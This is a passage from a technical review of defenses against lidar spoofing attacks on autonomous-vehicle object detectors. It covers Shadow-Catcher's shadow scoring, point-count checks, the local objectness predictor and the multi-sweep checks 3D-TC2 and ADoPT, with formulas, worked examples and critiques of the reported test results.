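Kobayashi and colleagues mounted their lidar 1.73 m above the ground, a typical height for a sensor on a car roof. With the sensor at that height, the child, who is 1 m tall, casts a shadow 8.2 m long. A car that is 1.5 m tall and extends from 6 m to 10 m away from the sensor casts a shadow 65 m long.

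| Object | Height h | Far side at d | H − h | Shadow length l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 1.0 m | 6 m | 0.73 m | 8.2 m |
| Car | 1.5 m | 10 m | 0.23 m | 65 m |
| Adult | 1.7 m | 6 m | 0.03 m | 340 m |
| Van | 2.0 m | 10 m | −0.27 m | −74 m |

The last two rows show why the formula needs a cap. The adult's shadow is longer than the range of most car lidars. If the object is exactly as tall as the sensor, the formula divides by zero, because the ray over its top is level and never reaches the ground. For anything taller, the ray points upward and the formula returns a meaningless negative length, when the true shadow on flat ground has no end. A program therefore has to cut the region off, for instance at the greatest distance from which the sensor still gets ground points. Hau and colleagues introduce l to account for the sensor's finite range, but they don't specify a cap.

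The formula is also very sensitive to height errors when the object is only slightly lower than the sensor. If the detector puts the top of the car's box 10 cm too low, the predicted shadow shrinks from 65 m to 42 m, and if 10 cm too high, it grows to 123 m.

Hau and colleagues compared the program's outlines with the 597 shadows they had drawn by hand. The median overlap (shared area divided by total area) was 0.76, and the mean was 0.73. The program tends to draw shadows too large because a bounding box is larger than the object inside it.

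The last step gives the region a height. In a flat version, every point above the outlined ground counts, including points from a tree branch or the upper part of a building behind the object. Hau and colleagues tried two ways to exclude these points. One was to follow the sloping ray over the top of the object, so that the region gets lower toward its far end. The other was to use a thin layer of constant height above the ground, with heights from 0.1 to 0.6 m. A layer of 0.2 m worked best. It includes the ground points that reveal a ghost object and excludes most points from things that hang or rise above the road.

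Starting the region behind the box also leaves out the road points underneath a ghost, which distort CARLO's fast test.

### Scoring the points in the shadow

A real shadow should contain no points, but in practice a few stray ones appear, mostly near the edges, where the outline extends beyond the actual shadow. Requiring a completely empty region would reject many real objects, so Shadow-Catcher weights each point by its position. Points near the object and near the center line count most.

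For each point, the program measures its distance to the near edge of the region (x_start), the far edge (x_end), the center line (x_mid) and the closer side (x_bound). It then computes two weights that decay exponentially:

w_start = exp( (ln 0.5 / α) × x_start / (x_start + x_end) )

w_mid = exp( (ln 0.5 / α) × x_mid / (x_mid + x_bound) )

The first fraction runs from 0 at the near edge to 1 at the far edge, and the second from 0 on the center line to 1 at the side. The parameter α sets how fast the weights fall. Each weight halves whenever its fraction grows by α. The smallest value that either weight can take is

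w_min = exp( ln 0.5 / α )

For a region with T points, the anomaly score is

score = ( Σ (w_start × w_mid) − T × w_min² ) / ( T × (1 − w_min²) )

where the sum covers all T points. This is the average weight of the points, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

If a region contains a single point at the center of the near edge, both fractions are 0, both weights are 1, and the score is (1 − w_min²) / (1 − w_min²) = 1. If the point is in a far corner instead, both fractions are 1, both weights equal w_min, and the score is (w_min² − w_min²) / (1 − w_min²) = 0. Both results hold for any α. Shadow-Catcher accepts an object as genuine if its score is below 0.2, so it rejects the object in the first case and accepts it in the second.

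Between these extremes, the result depends on α. Hau and colleagues publish no value for it, so the threshold of 0.2 means little by itself. With α at 0.5, w_min is 0.25. A single point halfway along the center line then scores 0.47, and one halfway along the region and halfway to the side scores exactly 0.2, the threshold. Points spread evenly along and across the region, roughly as on open road, score about 0.25, which makes the region anomalous. With α at 0.25, the same spread scores only 0.11 and passes. Real ground points are denser close to the sensor, which raises both scores somewhat.

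Because the score is an average, it doesn't depend on the number of points. One stray point just behind a real car produces the same score as a thousand points at that spot. If the region is empty, the formula becomes 0 / 0, so a program has to accept the object without computing a score. When a score reaches the threshold, Shadow-Catcher passes the region to a second classifier, which tries to tell ghosts from real objects whose shadows an attacker has filled with points.

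### Results on KITTI

For their main test, Hau and colleagues cut the points of real cars, pedestrians and cyclists out of KITTI scans. They trimmed each set of points to the usual limits on an attacker, placed it 5 to 8 m ahead of the sensor, and deleted the real points behind it. They did this in 200 random scans for each of the three object types, or 600 in all.

They first compared the scores of ghosts and real objects without fixing a threshold, using the standard area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen ghost scores higher than a randomly chosen real object, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With the 0.2 m layer, the AUC was 0.94 for cars, 0.95 for pedestrians and 0.96 for cyclists. The smaller ghosts were no harder to detect than the ghost cars, which supports the decision to ignore the points inside the box.

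With the threshold at 0.2, Shadow-Catcher flagged 94% of the ghosts and 6.9% of the real objects. That false-positive rate is high for a program that checks every object in every sweep. With ten real objects in view and ten sweeps a second, it would produce about seven false flags a second, before the second classifier clears some of them.

The test also favored the program in two ways. Hau and colleagues chose the layer height and the threshold using the same 600 scans from which they report the rates. They also took the boxes from KITTI's human labels and the known positions of the ghosts, so the boxes contained none of a detector's errors. A box that is too wide or too tall changes the outline of the shadow, as the example of the car showed.

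An independent test suggests that this matters. *Exorcising ''Wraith''* describes a version of Shadow-Catcher that checked the boxes PointPillars itself produced. At the recommended threshold of 0.2, average precision for cars fell from 72.34% to 50.58% on clean scans and from 70.06% to 47.72% on scans with Sun and colleagues' attack. The loss is far larger than one would expect if Shadow-Catcher wrongly flagged 6.9% of real objects. The paper also describes Shadow-Catcher as slightly more accurate on clean scans than the paper's own defense, which scored about 73%. That can only refer to the higher thresholds tested, 0.4 and 0.6.

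Less accurate boxes or a different choice of α could explain the loss. Whatever the cause, a developer has to retune the threshold of 0.2 for the detector and sensor in use. With a higher threshold, the check rejects fewer real cars but lets more ghosts through. In the tests in *Exorcising ''Wraith''*, Shadow-Catcher stopped fewer ghosts than the paper's own defense did.

### Where the check goes wrong

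Most of the ghosts that Shadow-Catcher missed were in places where the ground returned no points anyway. The program detects a ghost by the road points behind it, so when there are none, the empty region looks like the shadow of a real object.

Hau and colleagues attribute these gaps to the sensor's failure to measure the ground, and expect better lidars to reduce them. Better lidars may fill gaps caused by low resolution, but not those caused by the surface. A wet road reflects much of the light forward, away from the sensor. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022) found in *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* that wet roads were the main cause of lost road points in a large set of bad-weather recordings. Kobayashi and colleagues note that glass and fabrics that absorb infrared light also return little or nothing. A parked truck has a similar effect, since the ground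 in its shadow already returns no points. Hau and colleagues did not test Shadow-Catcher on wet roads, but it would probably miss more ghosts in the rain. Missing ground points don't cause it to flag real objects, though, because they can't make a genuine shadow look wrong.

The real objects the program flagged had a larger object behind them, whose points fell inside the predicted shadow. The oversized outline probably contributes. For example, a pedestrian's box is wider than their legs, so some rays pass beside the legs and hit the lower part of a van a little farther back. The resulting points can lie near the front of the shadow, where the weights are high.

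Hau and colleagues consider such mistakes less serious because the program will still accept the object behind, and the vehicle will react to it. This is reasonable if both objects are in the vehicle's lane. It is less reassuring if a child steps out in front of a van parked at the roadside, because the program's mistake would be to reject the child, and the vehicle has no reason to stop for the van.

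### Speed

Shadow-Catcher is fast because it considers only a thin layer of points and does not trace rays through a 3D grid. A Python implementation running on a six-core desktop processor took an average of 4.4 ms for a real car, 6.4 ms for a pedestrian and 3.3 ms for a cyclist. Ghosts took 17 to 20 ms because their shadows also go through the second classifier, which most objects on an ordinary drive would skip.

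Hau and colleagues report that their program, Shadow-Catcher, is at least 2.17 times as fast as CARLO. They compare 46.6 ms, a high estimate for a ghost car, with the 100 ms that CARLO's slow test takes. But CARLO rarely runs the slow test, so for ordinary traffic it is fairer to compare Shadow-Catcher's 4.4 ms with CARLO's average of 8.5 ms, though these were measured on different computers. *Exorcising ''Wraith''* reports timings from one machine, which show a much clearer advantage for Shadow-Catcher. Processing a scan took 60 ms without a defense, 89 ms with Shadow-Catcher and 503 ms with CARLO's fast test alone. These times are for rebuilt versions, and a more efficient CARLO would narrow the gap.

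### Using shadows to find hidden objects

Shadows can also reveal a real object that an attacker has hidden from the detector. In *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Hau, Demetriou and Lupu (2022) searched the ground for empty patches and traced them back to the obstacles that caused them. This method matched 98.4% of 10,426 labeled objects but took 36.5 seconds per scan. In a later test in *You Can't See Me*, it found none of the objects whose points an attacker had completely removed.

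## Checking the number of points against the distance

CARLO and Shadow-Catcher look for rays that a real object would have blocked. A simpler check compares the number of points inside the bounding box with the number a real object of that size would return at that distance. Detectors don't make this comparison. Sun and colleagues showed that a cluster of 38 points could be accepted as a car 6 m away. Although the expected count is easy to derive, it is hard to turn into a rule because a real car that is mostly hidden also returns few points. The best-tested defense of this kind therefore uses a small neural network trained to recognize normal counts.

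### How many points a car should return

A lidar fires its rays at fixed angular steps, so the number that hit an object depends on how large the object looks from the sensor. For a flat surface facing the sensor, the expected number of points is

N = (angular width / Δθ) × (angular height / Δφ)

where Δθ and Δφ are the angular steps of the front view. The first factor is the number of columns that the surface covers there, and the second is the number of rows. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) uses the same estimate, rows times columns, for the lidar of a farm robot.

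If an object of width w and height h is small compared with its distance r, its angular width in radians is about w / r and its angular height about h / r. This gives

N ≈ w × h / (r² × Δθ × Δφ)

Doubling an object's distance from the lidar halves both its angular width and its angular height, so it returns a quarter of the points.

For the 64-beam sensor that recorded KITTI, *Training a Fast Object Detector for LiDAR Range Images Using Labeled Data* (2019) gives about 2,083 columns per turn, or a horizontal step of 0.173°. *AdaSplats* (2022), a paper on simulating lidars, gives an average vertical step of 0.419°. Suppose the sensor is 1.73 m above the road and faces the rear of a car, treated as a flat rectangle 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high that stands on the road.

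| | Car's rear at 6 m | Car's rear at 30 m |
|---|---|---|
| Angular width | 17.1° | 3.4° |
| Angular height | 13.9° | 2.9° |
| Columns | 99 | 20 |
| Rows | 33 | 7 |
| Expected points | about 3,270 | about 140 |

These numbers are approximate. The sensor's beams are about a third of a degree apart near the horizon and farther apart lower down. At 30 m, the whole car lies within about 3° of the horizon, so 170 points is a better estimate at that distance.

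A developer can't adapt the expected point count to another sensor just by scaling it by the number of beams. *MR-LiDAR* (2026), a benchmark of roadside lidars, reports how many points four sensor configurations returned from a car. The 80-beam and 128-beam configurations returned nearly identical counts at every distance, because the vertical spacing of the beams matters as well as their number. The expected count therefore has to come from the sensor's actual beam angles or from recordings made with the same model.

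### Average counts in KITTI

Hau and colleagues counted the points in every labeled box across 7,481 KITTI scans and averaged the counts within distance bands. Their published table has no band for 30 to 35 m. The third column below gives the number of points the formula predicts for the rear of the example car at the middle of each band.

| Distance | Cars | Formula for a car's rear | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
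|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 4,858 | – | 1,187 | 1,718 |
| 5–10 m | 2,040 | 2,180 | 455 | 651 |
| 10–15 m | 865 | 780 | 207 | 263 |
| 15–20 m | 405 | 400 | 99 | 125 |
| 20–25 m | 208 | 240 | 62 | 78 |
| 25–30 m | 117 | 160 | 42 | 53 |
| 35–40 m | 73 | 87 | 27 | 37 |
| 40–45 m | 51 | 68 | 29 | 17 |
| 45–50 m | 36 | 54 | 16 | 12 |

The formula doesn't suit the nearest band, where the lower part of a car can be below the sensor's lowest beam. From 5 to 20 m it is within 10% of the measured averages, and beyond that it is too high by up to half. The close agreement is partly luck, because the averages mix cars seen from the side, which show more surface than a car's rear, with partly hidden cars, which show less.

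The table also shows that the check has to take into account the object's class or size as well as its distance, since a pedestrian 5 to 10 m away returns about as many points as a car at 15 to 20 m. Ignoring distance would be worse. Over all distances, KITTI cars average 478 points, pedestrians 206 and cyclists 174, so a ghost of 200 points would not stand out. At 6 m, however, the same ghost has about 6% of the points expected from a car's rear.

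### Why a fixed threshold fails

The obvious rule is to reject an object if it has fewer points than some fixed share of the expected number. With the share at 15%, the rear of a car at 6 m would need about 490 points, so a spoofed one with 200 would be rejected.

Suppose a real car is 8 m away and a van hides nine tenths of its rear. The rear would return about 1,900 points in full view, but only 190, or 10%, remain, so the rule wrongly rejects the car. Lowering the required share to 5% would make the rule accept this car, but it would also accept the 200-point ghost.

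*Exorcising ''Wraith''* confirms this problem with a plot of distance against point density for 1,000 real KITTI cars and 1,000 forged ones. It defines density as the number of points divided by the volume of the bounding box. The density of the real cars fell with distance, while forged cars could be both near and sparse. However, some real cars were also near and sparse, mainly because other vehicles hid parts of them, so no line through the plot would separate the two groups.

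Rain also makes real objects sparser. In Capraru, Lupu and colleagues, in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*, the power of an echo from distance z in rain of R millimeters per hour is proportional to

(1 / z²) × exp(−2 × 0.01 × R^0.6 × z)

In heavy rain of 30 mm per hour, an echo from 10 m away has 21% of its strength in dry air, and one from 30 m has 1%. Echoes too weak to register produce no point, so counts fall faster with distance than the square law predicts. In one example from Capraru and colleagues, the count for a target 13 m away varied between 50 and 100 points as the rain varied between 40 and 10 mm per hour. A threshold tuned on dry roads would reject more real cars in such weather.

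Software could correct for hidden parts by ignoring the rays that a nearer object blocks and counting how many of the rest return a point from the object being checked. That would measure ray coverage, making the check similar to CARLO's. *Exorcising ''Wraith''* instead uses a neural network to learn which combinations of distance and density occur in real objects.

### The local objectness predictor

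The network is called the local objectness predictor. "Objectness" is the estimated chance that something belongs to a real object, and "local" means that the network judges small parts of an object separately. Like CARLO, it works alongside an existing detector. The procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the ground into squares 1 m on a side. The column of space above each square is a pillar.
2. Label the pillars in the training scans. A pillar gets a 1 if, seen from above, it overlaps the box of any labeled object, however slightly, and a 0 otherwise.
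3. Take up to 1,024 points from each pillar. If there are more, choose at random, and if there are fewer, fill the remaining places with zeros.
4. Describe each point with seven numbers: its three coordinates, its brightness, its two horizontal offsets from the center of the pillar, and its distance from the sensor.
5. Train a standard point cloud network, either PointNet or DGCNN, to predict the label of a pillar from its points.
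6. When the detector reports an object, run the trained network on the pillars that overlap the object's box. Each pillar receives a 0 or a 1. If the share of ones is no higher than a boundary B, set to 0.5 or 0.6 in the main tests, delete the object.

The researchers call the training self-supervised because it needs no new labels. Its labels still come from boxes that people drew, but any dataset for training a detector already contains those boxes.

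Most pillars hold no part of an object, so the researchers discard empty-labeled pillars at random until there are at most 1.5 of them for each pillar labeled 1. They also use a training loss that concentrates on difficult cases:

loss = −(1 − p)² × log p

Here p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The first factor multiplies the loss by 0.01 when p is 0.9 and by 0.25 when p is 0.5.

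The distance in step 4 adds no information beyond the three coordinates, but in preliminary experiments the network was much worse at telling forged objects from real ones without it. The network needs no separate input for density because it receives all the points in the pillar, up to the limit of 1,024.

Judging parts of a car separately should help when the car is partly hidden. A van may hide half of a car, but the visible half still returns the normal number of points for its distance. An attacker with 200 points can't match that density across a car. In the example at 6 m, a 1 m wide strip of the car's rear should return about 1,800 points, and 200 points at that density would cover only a 40 cm square. How well this works depends largely on how the vote treats pillars that are empty because something hides them, which the paper doesn't discuss.

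The paper's own argument for the local approach is weaker. The researchers compared forged cars with a real car, first as wholes and then pillar by pillar, using a standard measure of the distance between two sets of points. The average difference was larger pillar by pillar for 55.7% of the forged cars. But the measure compares the points in one pillar with the entire real car, so a fragment of a genuine car would also appear very different. The researchers don't report making that comparison with genuine cars, so the tests of the finished predictor are better evidence.

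### Results on KITTI

The researchers attacked three detectors trained on KITTI: PointPillars, PointRCNN and PV-RCNN, which combines features of individual points with features of small cubes of space. They assumed at most 200 false points and used three kinds of attack:

- The attack by Sun and colleagues, which replays fragments of hidden or distant cars.
- A variant of the 2019 attack on Apollo, which scatters points in a chosen area and then shifts them to raise the detector's confidence.
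- A 2021 attack with a small, specially shaped object that the detector mistakes for a car. The researchers simulated the object's points and did not build it. They used this attack only on PointRCNN.

According to *Exorcising ''Wraith''*, the predictor removed at least 70% of the forged cars in most cases, compared with less than 30% for the best earlier defense. This figure may be somewhat high because the paper's graphs measure the defense's success as one minus the attack success rate, which also counts attacks that would have failed without the defense. If an attack works 80% of the time without a defense and 30% with it, the graph shows 70%, but the defense has removed only 62.5% of the forged cars.

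The predictor did not reduce accuracy on clean scans. The table gives average precision and ordinary precision (the share of reported cars that are real). The ranges cover both networks and both values of B.

| Detector | Average precision, alone | With predictor | Precision, alone | With predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 72.34% | 72.73–73.63% | 78.99% | 81.77–83.90% |
| PointRCNN | 75.13% | 76.37–76.84% | 75.04% | 79.29–81.52% |
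| PV-RCNN | 73.32% | 73.65–74.50% | 73.12% | 77.85–80.34% |

Precision rises because the predictor also deletes some of the detector's ordinary mistakes. The figures show less clearly how many real cars it deletes, because the researchers computed average precision at eleven levels of recall (the share of real cars found), spaced ten percentage points apart. A detector could lose a few percent of the real cars without lowering its score if its recall stayed between the same two levels.

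The conference slides for *Exorcising ''Wraith''* give the distances at which false positives occurred. About 13% were within 10 m of the sensor and another 3.6% between 10 and 20 m, which leaves about 83% farther away. The researchers argue that distant mistakes do little harm, since the vehicle's tracking software keeps tracking an object for a while after the detector loses it. They put the chance of missing a distant object in several consecutive scans at less than 0.1%. The paper doesn't show this calculation, and if it treats the scans as independent, the figure is too low, because a car behind a parked van, for example, looks much the same a tenth of a second later. The mistakes within 10 m are the most likely to matter, and the slides don't say how many cars that 13% represents.

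There is less evidence for other objects and sensors. On clean scans, the predictor raised PointRCNN's precision for pedestrians from 47% to between 49% and 51%. However, none of the attacks forged a pedestrian, and a pedestrian's box touches so few pillars that one or two of them may decide the majority vote. *Exorcising ''Wraith''* mentions in its introduction recordings from a driving test with a 128-beam Velodyne lidar, but reports no separate results for them. In a smaller experiment with EPNet, a detector that combines lidar with camera images, the predictor reduced the success rate of Sun and colleagues' attack from 44% to less than 3%.

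### Driving tests in simulation

The first version of the predictor was far too slow to use in a vehicle. Running the network on every pillar in the scan raised the processing time from 0.06 seconds to 1.3 seconds with PointNet and 1.6 seconds with DGCNN. But only pillars that overlap a reported box and contain points need a score, and the program can process them in batches. With these changes, the PointNet version added about 9 ms to the 33 ms that detection took in Apollo 6.0.0.

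The researchers tested this version in the LGSVL driving simulator, on a single-lane road and a simulated city street with random traffic. The tests were closed-loop, so the simulated car acted on what its software detected, and its movements determined what the lidar recorded next. Sun and colleagues' attack fooled Apollo's detector in 53.66% of attempts without the predictor and in none with it. The predictor also raised precision, the share of reported objects that were real, from 8.33% to 100%. Because so few of the original detections were real objects, the test is weak evidence of whether the predictor would keep all the real objects in dense traffic.

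In a second experiment, the researchers measured the effect on driving by inserting five forged cars that had already fooled a detector for at least one scan into 15 simulated drives. They counted a harsh braking event if the planning software ordered a stop in less than one second with nothing real ahead. This happened in two of the 15 drives without the predictor and in none with it.

Two harsh-braking events in 30 drives are too few to show that the predictor prevents harsh braking. If it had no effect, both events would fall in the unprotected group by chance about 24% of the time. Even unprotected, the car completed 13 of 15 drives without braking harshly, so a forged car that appears in one scan doesn't necessarily cause an emergency stop.

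### An attacker who knows about the predictor

The researchers also tested an adaptive attacker with full access to both the detector and the predictor. They modified the attack that scatters and shifts points so that it optimized for both a high confidence score from the detector and a high objectness score from the predictor. They also replaced its single adjustment of the points with many small ones, a stronger method known as projected gradient descent. The ranges again cover both networks and both values of B.

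| Detector | Attack success without the predictor | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 45–46% | 13–22% |
| PointRCNN | 9% | 3–5% |
| PV-RCNN | 13% | 6–7% |

The predictor removed between 41% and 72% of the ghosts that would otherwise have succeeded, and close to half for most combinations of detector and settings. Knowing about the predictor therefore seems to help the attacker, although these figures are not strictly comparable with the 70% for ordinary attacks.

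The results for PointRCNN and PV-RCNN mean little, because the attack rarely worked on them even without a defense. The PointPillars results are more useful. The researchers suggest that the attack has difficulty because its two goals require conflicting changes to the points. This is plausible, but they call the study preliminary, and a weak search would produce the same results. Unlike the adaptive tests of CARLO and SVF, this one adjusted the points individually, but it did not start from the replayed fragments that had worked best against undefended detectors.

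The limit of 200 points matters more than the search method. It was already out of date when the researchers presented their work in 2023, and their slides cite an attack device that could forge up to 2,500 points. In *ATLAS*, Zhang and colleagues treat 100 to 200 points as typical of early devices and use 500 to 1,000 in their hardest setting. They put the maximum for the strongest device at 4,200 points in any arrangement, more than the 3,270 that the car's rear in the example should return at 6 m. An attacker who could aim all of these points accurately could make the ghost as dense as a real car at that distance.

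### Newer checks and injected points with normal density

Hallyburton and Pajic (2026), in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, tested an attack that gives the attacker full control over point density. With technical help from the manufacturer, they installed malicious software in a 128-beam lidar and used it to insert the shape of a person into the scan. Unlike laser spoofing, this attack sends no false signal through the air, so the usual limits on aim and timing don't apply.

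The spacing between neighboring points on a real surface grows in proportion to distance. The inserted person stood 2.0 m from the sensor and had a spacing of 1.3 cm, while real pedestrians at 3.7 m had a spacing of 2.3 cm. Both are a little over 0.6 cm per meter of distance. Hallyburton and Pajic also report that the inserted person had within 5% as many points per unit of volume as the real pedestrians. That comparison presumably allows for the difference in distance, since the spacings alone imply about three times the density at 2.0 m. They conclude that a density filter can't reliably detect such an object. The comparison comes from a single scene, but the reasoning applies whenever the attacker can choose the position of every point.

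Recent work on learned checks has mostly addressed threats other than spoofing. *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) deals with physical objects that an attacker places in the scene to mislead the detector. Such an object reflects the lidar's own pulses, so its point density is normal for its actual size and distance. A density check could still help if the detector draws a car-sized box around something much smaller. In tests on KITTI, the paper's local objectness predictor raised PointRCNN's average precision under the specially shaped object attack from 62% to between 71% and 73%.

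*Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for unusual objects in general rather than spoofed ones. One part learns to reconstruct normal scenes, so a large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly. The researchers found that the error at individual points does not reliably separate anomalies from the normal variety of outdoor scans, much as density alone fails to separate ghosts from partly hidden cars. The reconstruction part therefore looks for patterns in the errors across the network's features, over time and across space. A second part judges whether an object fits a known category, and the researchers combine the two because they capture different evidence. At the same false-alarm rate on background points, the reconstruction part found more of the objects that the category part had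 missed entirely.

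## Checking whether the object persists and moves plausibly across sweeps

CARLO, Shadow-Catcher and the local objectness predictor each examine one sweep at a time. Comparing several sweeps provides more evidence, because a real object can't move far in the tenth of a second between them. A person running at 5 m/s covers half a meter in that time, and a car at 20 m/s covers 2 m. If a detector reports a car 6 m ahead, where the last sweep recorded bare asphalt and no vehicle within several meters, no real car could have arrived there in time. This evidence remains useful even against an attacker who can match the point density of a real car.

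Vehicles already use some of it for tracking. A tracker links detections from successive sweeps into paths, and Hallyburton and colleagues expect isolated false detections to fail against a vehicle that collects data over time. But a ghost that lasts for several sweeps can get a track like any other object. Two defenses, 3D-TC2 and ADoPT, therefore look for objects that have no past. (PercepGuard, a 2023 defense for camera images, also uses motion over time, but it tests whether an object moves like the class the detector assigned to it, such as a person, and not whether the object exists.)

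### Comparing detections with predicted motion

You, Hau and Demetriou built 3D-TC2, short for 3D Temporal Consistency Check, in 2021. The program works in four steps:

1. Turn the recent sweeps into flat images of the scene from above.
2. Predict from these images where each moving or standing object should be now.
3. Run the vehicle's usual object detector on the current sweep.
4. Compare each reported box with the prediction, and flag the box if the prediction has nothing there to support it.

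Suppose a real car was 12.0 m ahead three sweeps ago, then 12.5 m, then 13.0 m. Its predicted distance in the current sweep is 13.5 m, so the earlier data support a box at 13.4 m. If the detector also reports a car at 6 m, where the earlier images show empty road, the earlier data don't support that box.

The prototype had an attack detection rate of more than 98% and a recall of 91% for spoofed cars. It ran at 41 Hz, or about 24 ms per check, which is fast enough for a lidar that turns ten times a second.

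The test was small. Cho and colleagues report that the attacked scans came from the reduced version of nuScenes, a driving dataset recorded with a 32-beam lidar. That version has ten 20-second scenes, a little over three minutes of driving in total. The ghosts had up to 200 points and were dense enough for a person to recognize their shape.

3D-TC2 also depends on how accurately the detector's bounding boxes fit objects. A badly fitted box can make a real object seem to be in the wrong place, and boxes are least accurate around small or distant objects. When Cho and colleagues re-tested 3D-TC2, it detected far fewer ghost pedestrians than ghost cars.

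### Comparing the points themselves

Cho and colleagues designed ADoPT to work without bounding boxes. It compares the points in the current sweep with those in the previous ten sweeps (one second) and looks for groups of points with no counterpart in the earlier sweeps.

The first step is to estimate scene flow, which is how far and in which direction each point moved between two sweeps. ADoPT uses a small neural network that takes a point's position and returns its displacement. The network needs no training data. ADoPT fits it from scratch to each pair of sweeps, adjusting it 30 times to bring the earlier sweep's points as close as possible to the later sweep's.

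The standard measure of closeness is the Chamfer distance. If F₁ is the earlier sweep after its points have moved and F₂ is the later sweep, then

Chamfer distance = Σ (squared distance from p to the nearest point of F₂) + Σ (squared distance from q to the nearest point of F₁)

where the first sum covers every point p in F₁ and the second every point q in F₂.

The second sum causes trouble during an attack. A false point in the later sweep has no true counterpart, but the sum still falls if something moves toward it. The fitted motion therefore tends to pull points off a nearby real car and toward the ghost, which gives the ghost an apparent past. Cho and colleagues counter this with a coherence loss, which penalizes different motions within one object:

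coherence loss = (1 / N²) × Σ M(pᵢ, pⱼ) × w(pᵢ, pⱼ) × ‖f(pᵢ) − f(pⱼ)‖²

The sum covers all pairs of points in the earlier sweep. M is 1 if the two points belong to the same cluster and 0 otherwise, f is a point's displacement, and N is the number of points that belong to any cluster. The weight w could make close neighbors count more, but the researchers set it to 1 for every pair. A car adds nothing to the loss if all its points have the same displacement, but the loss rises if a few of them drift toward a ghost.

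The program minimizes

total loss = α × Chamfer distance + β × coherence loss

with α = 1 and β = 2. Anyone rebuilding ADoPT should probably average the Chamfer distance over the points. As published, it is a plain sum, while the coherence loss is divided by N², so in a sweep with thousands of points the coherence loss would have almost no effect.

The second step moves all ten past sweeps forward to the present. ADoPT makes one new motion estimate per sweep and reuses it for the older ones, because estimating every motion anew for each sweep would take far too long. In the researchers' example, with 0.1 seconds per estimate and ten past sweeps, it would take ten seconds. ADoPT divides space into small cubes and moves each older point by the latest displacement estimated for the cube that contains it. If that cube has no estimate, ADoPT uses the average of the neighboring cubes.

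The third step overlays the shifted past points on the current sweep and labels each point as past or present. DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, then groups points that lie close together and discards isolated ones. ADoPT removes every cluster that contains a past point, because something was already there, and keeps those made up only of present points. In one attacked sweep, DBSCAN found 53 clusters, and only the ghost car remained after the removal.

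Finally, ADoPT gives the sweep a score based on the remaining clusters and flags it if the score exceeds 15. Clean sweeps scored 4.3 on average and attacked ones 35.3. The plain Chamfer distance, which averaged 0.11 and 0.13 respectively, could not separate them. The paper describes clean sweeps as having no clusters left, but their average score suggests that some still have them.

### ADoPT's results

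Cho and colleagues tested two kinds of attack on nuScenes scans. The dense attack, which used up to 200 points, fooled the detectors 96% to 97% of the time, while the sparse attack, which used up to 64, fooled them less than 21% of the time.

| Ghost | Attacked sweeps flagged | Clean sweeps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dense car | 97.2% | 4.5% |
| Dense cyclist | 98.3% | 4.5% |
| Dense pedestrian | 95.2% | 4.5% |
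| Sparse car | 85.4% | 9.3% |

The high rate for pedestrians is the main achievement, since small ghosts are hard to detect with checks that rely on bounding boxes. The false-positive rates are less encouraging, because at ten sweeps a second, 4.5% means a false alarm about every two seconds and 9.3% means almost one a second.

A vehicle would probably perform somewhat worse than the table shows. The researchers chose the clustering limits that gave the best balance of true and false alarms, and reported the rates for those limits. They also used different limits for the two attacks. For dense ghosts, a cluster needed at least 17 points with a distance limit of 0.25 m, and for sparse ghosts at least 9 points with a limit of 0.75 m. A vehicle can't tell in advance which attack to expect. It could run the clustering with both sets of limits, but then it would get the false alarms of both.

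Speed is a bigger obstacle. ADoPT took 2.1 seconds per sweep on a server with a graphics card. Larger cubes, which leave fewer points to process, cut this to 0.7 seconds but reduced detection accuracy to about 87% of its original level. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 29 m in 2.1 seconds and almost 10 m in 0.7 seconds, so in both cases it would pass a ghost 5 to 8 m ahead before the result arrived. Cho and colleagues expect to save more time with lower-precision arithmetic and a partly pretrained network.

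Most of the ghosts that ADoPT missed were touching a real object. DBSCAN merges the two into one cluster, which passes the check because it contains points from earlier sweeps. The researchers consider these misses mostly harmless because the vehicle has to avoid the real object anyway. That is true of a ghost attached to the car ahead, but it is less convincing for one extending from a parked van into the lane, because the vehicle would otherwise drive past the van without braking.

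### A pedestrian stepping out from behind a van

A real object can also appear suddenly, without having been detected in earlier sweeps. Suppose a van is parked on the right, with its left side 2 m to the right of the sensor's path and its far end 13 m ahead. A pedestrian crosses the road from right to left 14 m ahead, 1 m beyond the van. The sensor's line of sight past the van's far left corner meets the pedestrian's path 2.15 m to the right of the sensor's path. The van blocks every ray to the pedestrian until they reach that line.

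At a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, the pedestrian advances 14 cm per sweep, so a body 50 cm wide takes about four sweeps to come fully into view. Pedestrians in KITTI return 207 points on average at 10 to 15 m, so the first 14 cm should return around 58 points on a similar sensor. A 32-beam lidar would return fewer.

ADoPT would flag these first points because there are enough of them to form a cluster under either set of limits, they are too far from the van to merge with it, and no past point lies among them. In the next sweep, a tenth of a second later, the visible part of the pedestrian is 28 cm wide. The cluster now contains past points, which cover the first 14 cm, so ADoPT accepts it.

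3D-TC2 might handle the pedestrian slightly better because it checks an object only after the detector reports it. The detector may not recognize a person from 14 cm of their body, and by the time it reports a pedestrian, two or three sweeps later, the earlier images already contain some of the person's points. If the detector recognizes the person immediately, 3D-TC2 has no prediction to support the box and flags it.

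If the pedestrian had walked out within 75 cm of the van, ADoPT with the limits for sparse ghosts would probably have merged the two and accepted the pedestrian immediately. This merging helps keep ADoPT from rejecting real people who emerge close to other objects, but it also lets attached ghosts through.

Keeping a longer history could help if the sensor saw the pedestrian before they went behind the van, but not if they were never visible. A person takes 3.6 seconds to walk the length of a 5 m van, and ADoPT keeps only one second of history. Cho and colleagues found nearly the same accuracy with histories of 2 to 15 sweeps and lower accuracy with longer ones, probably because small errors in the estimated motion add up.

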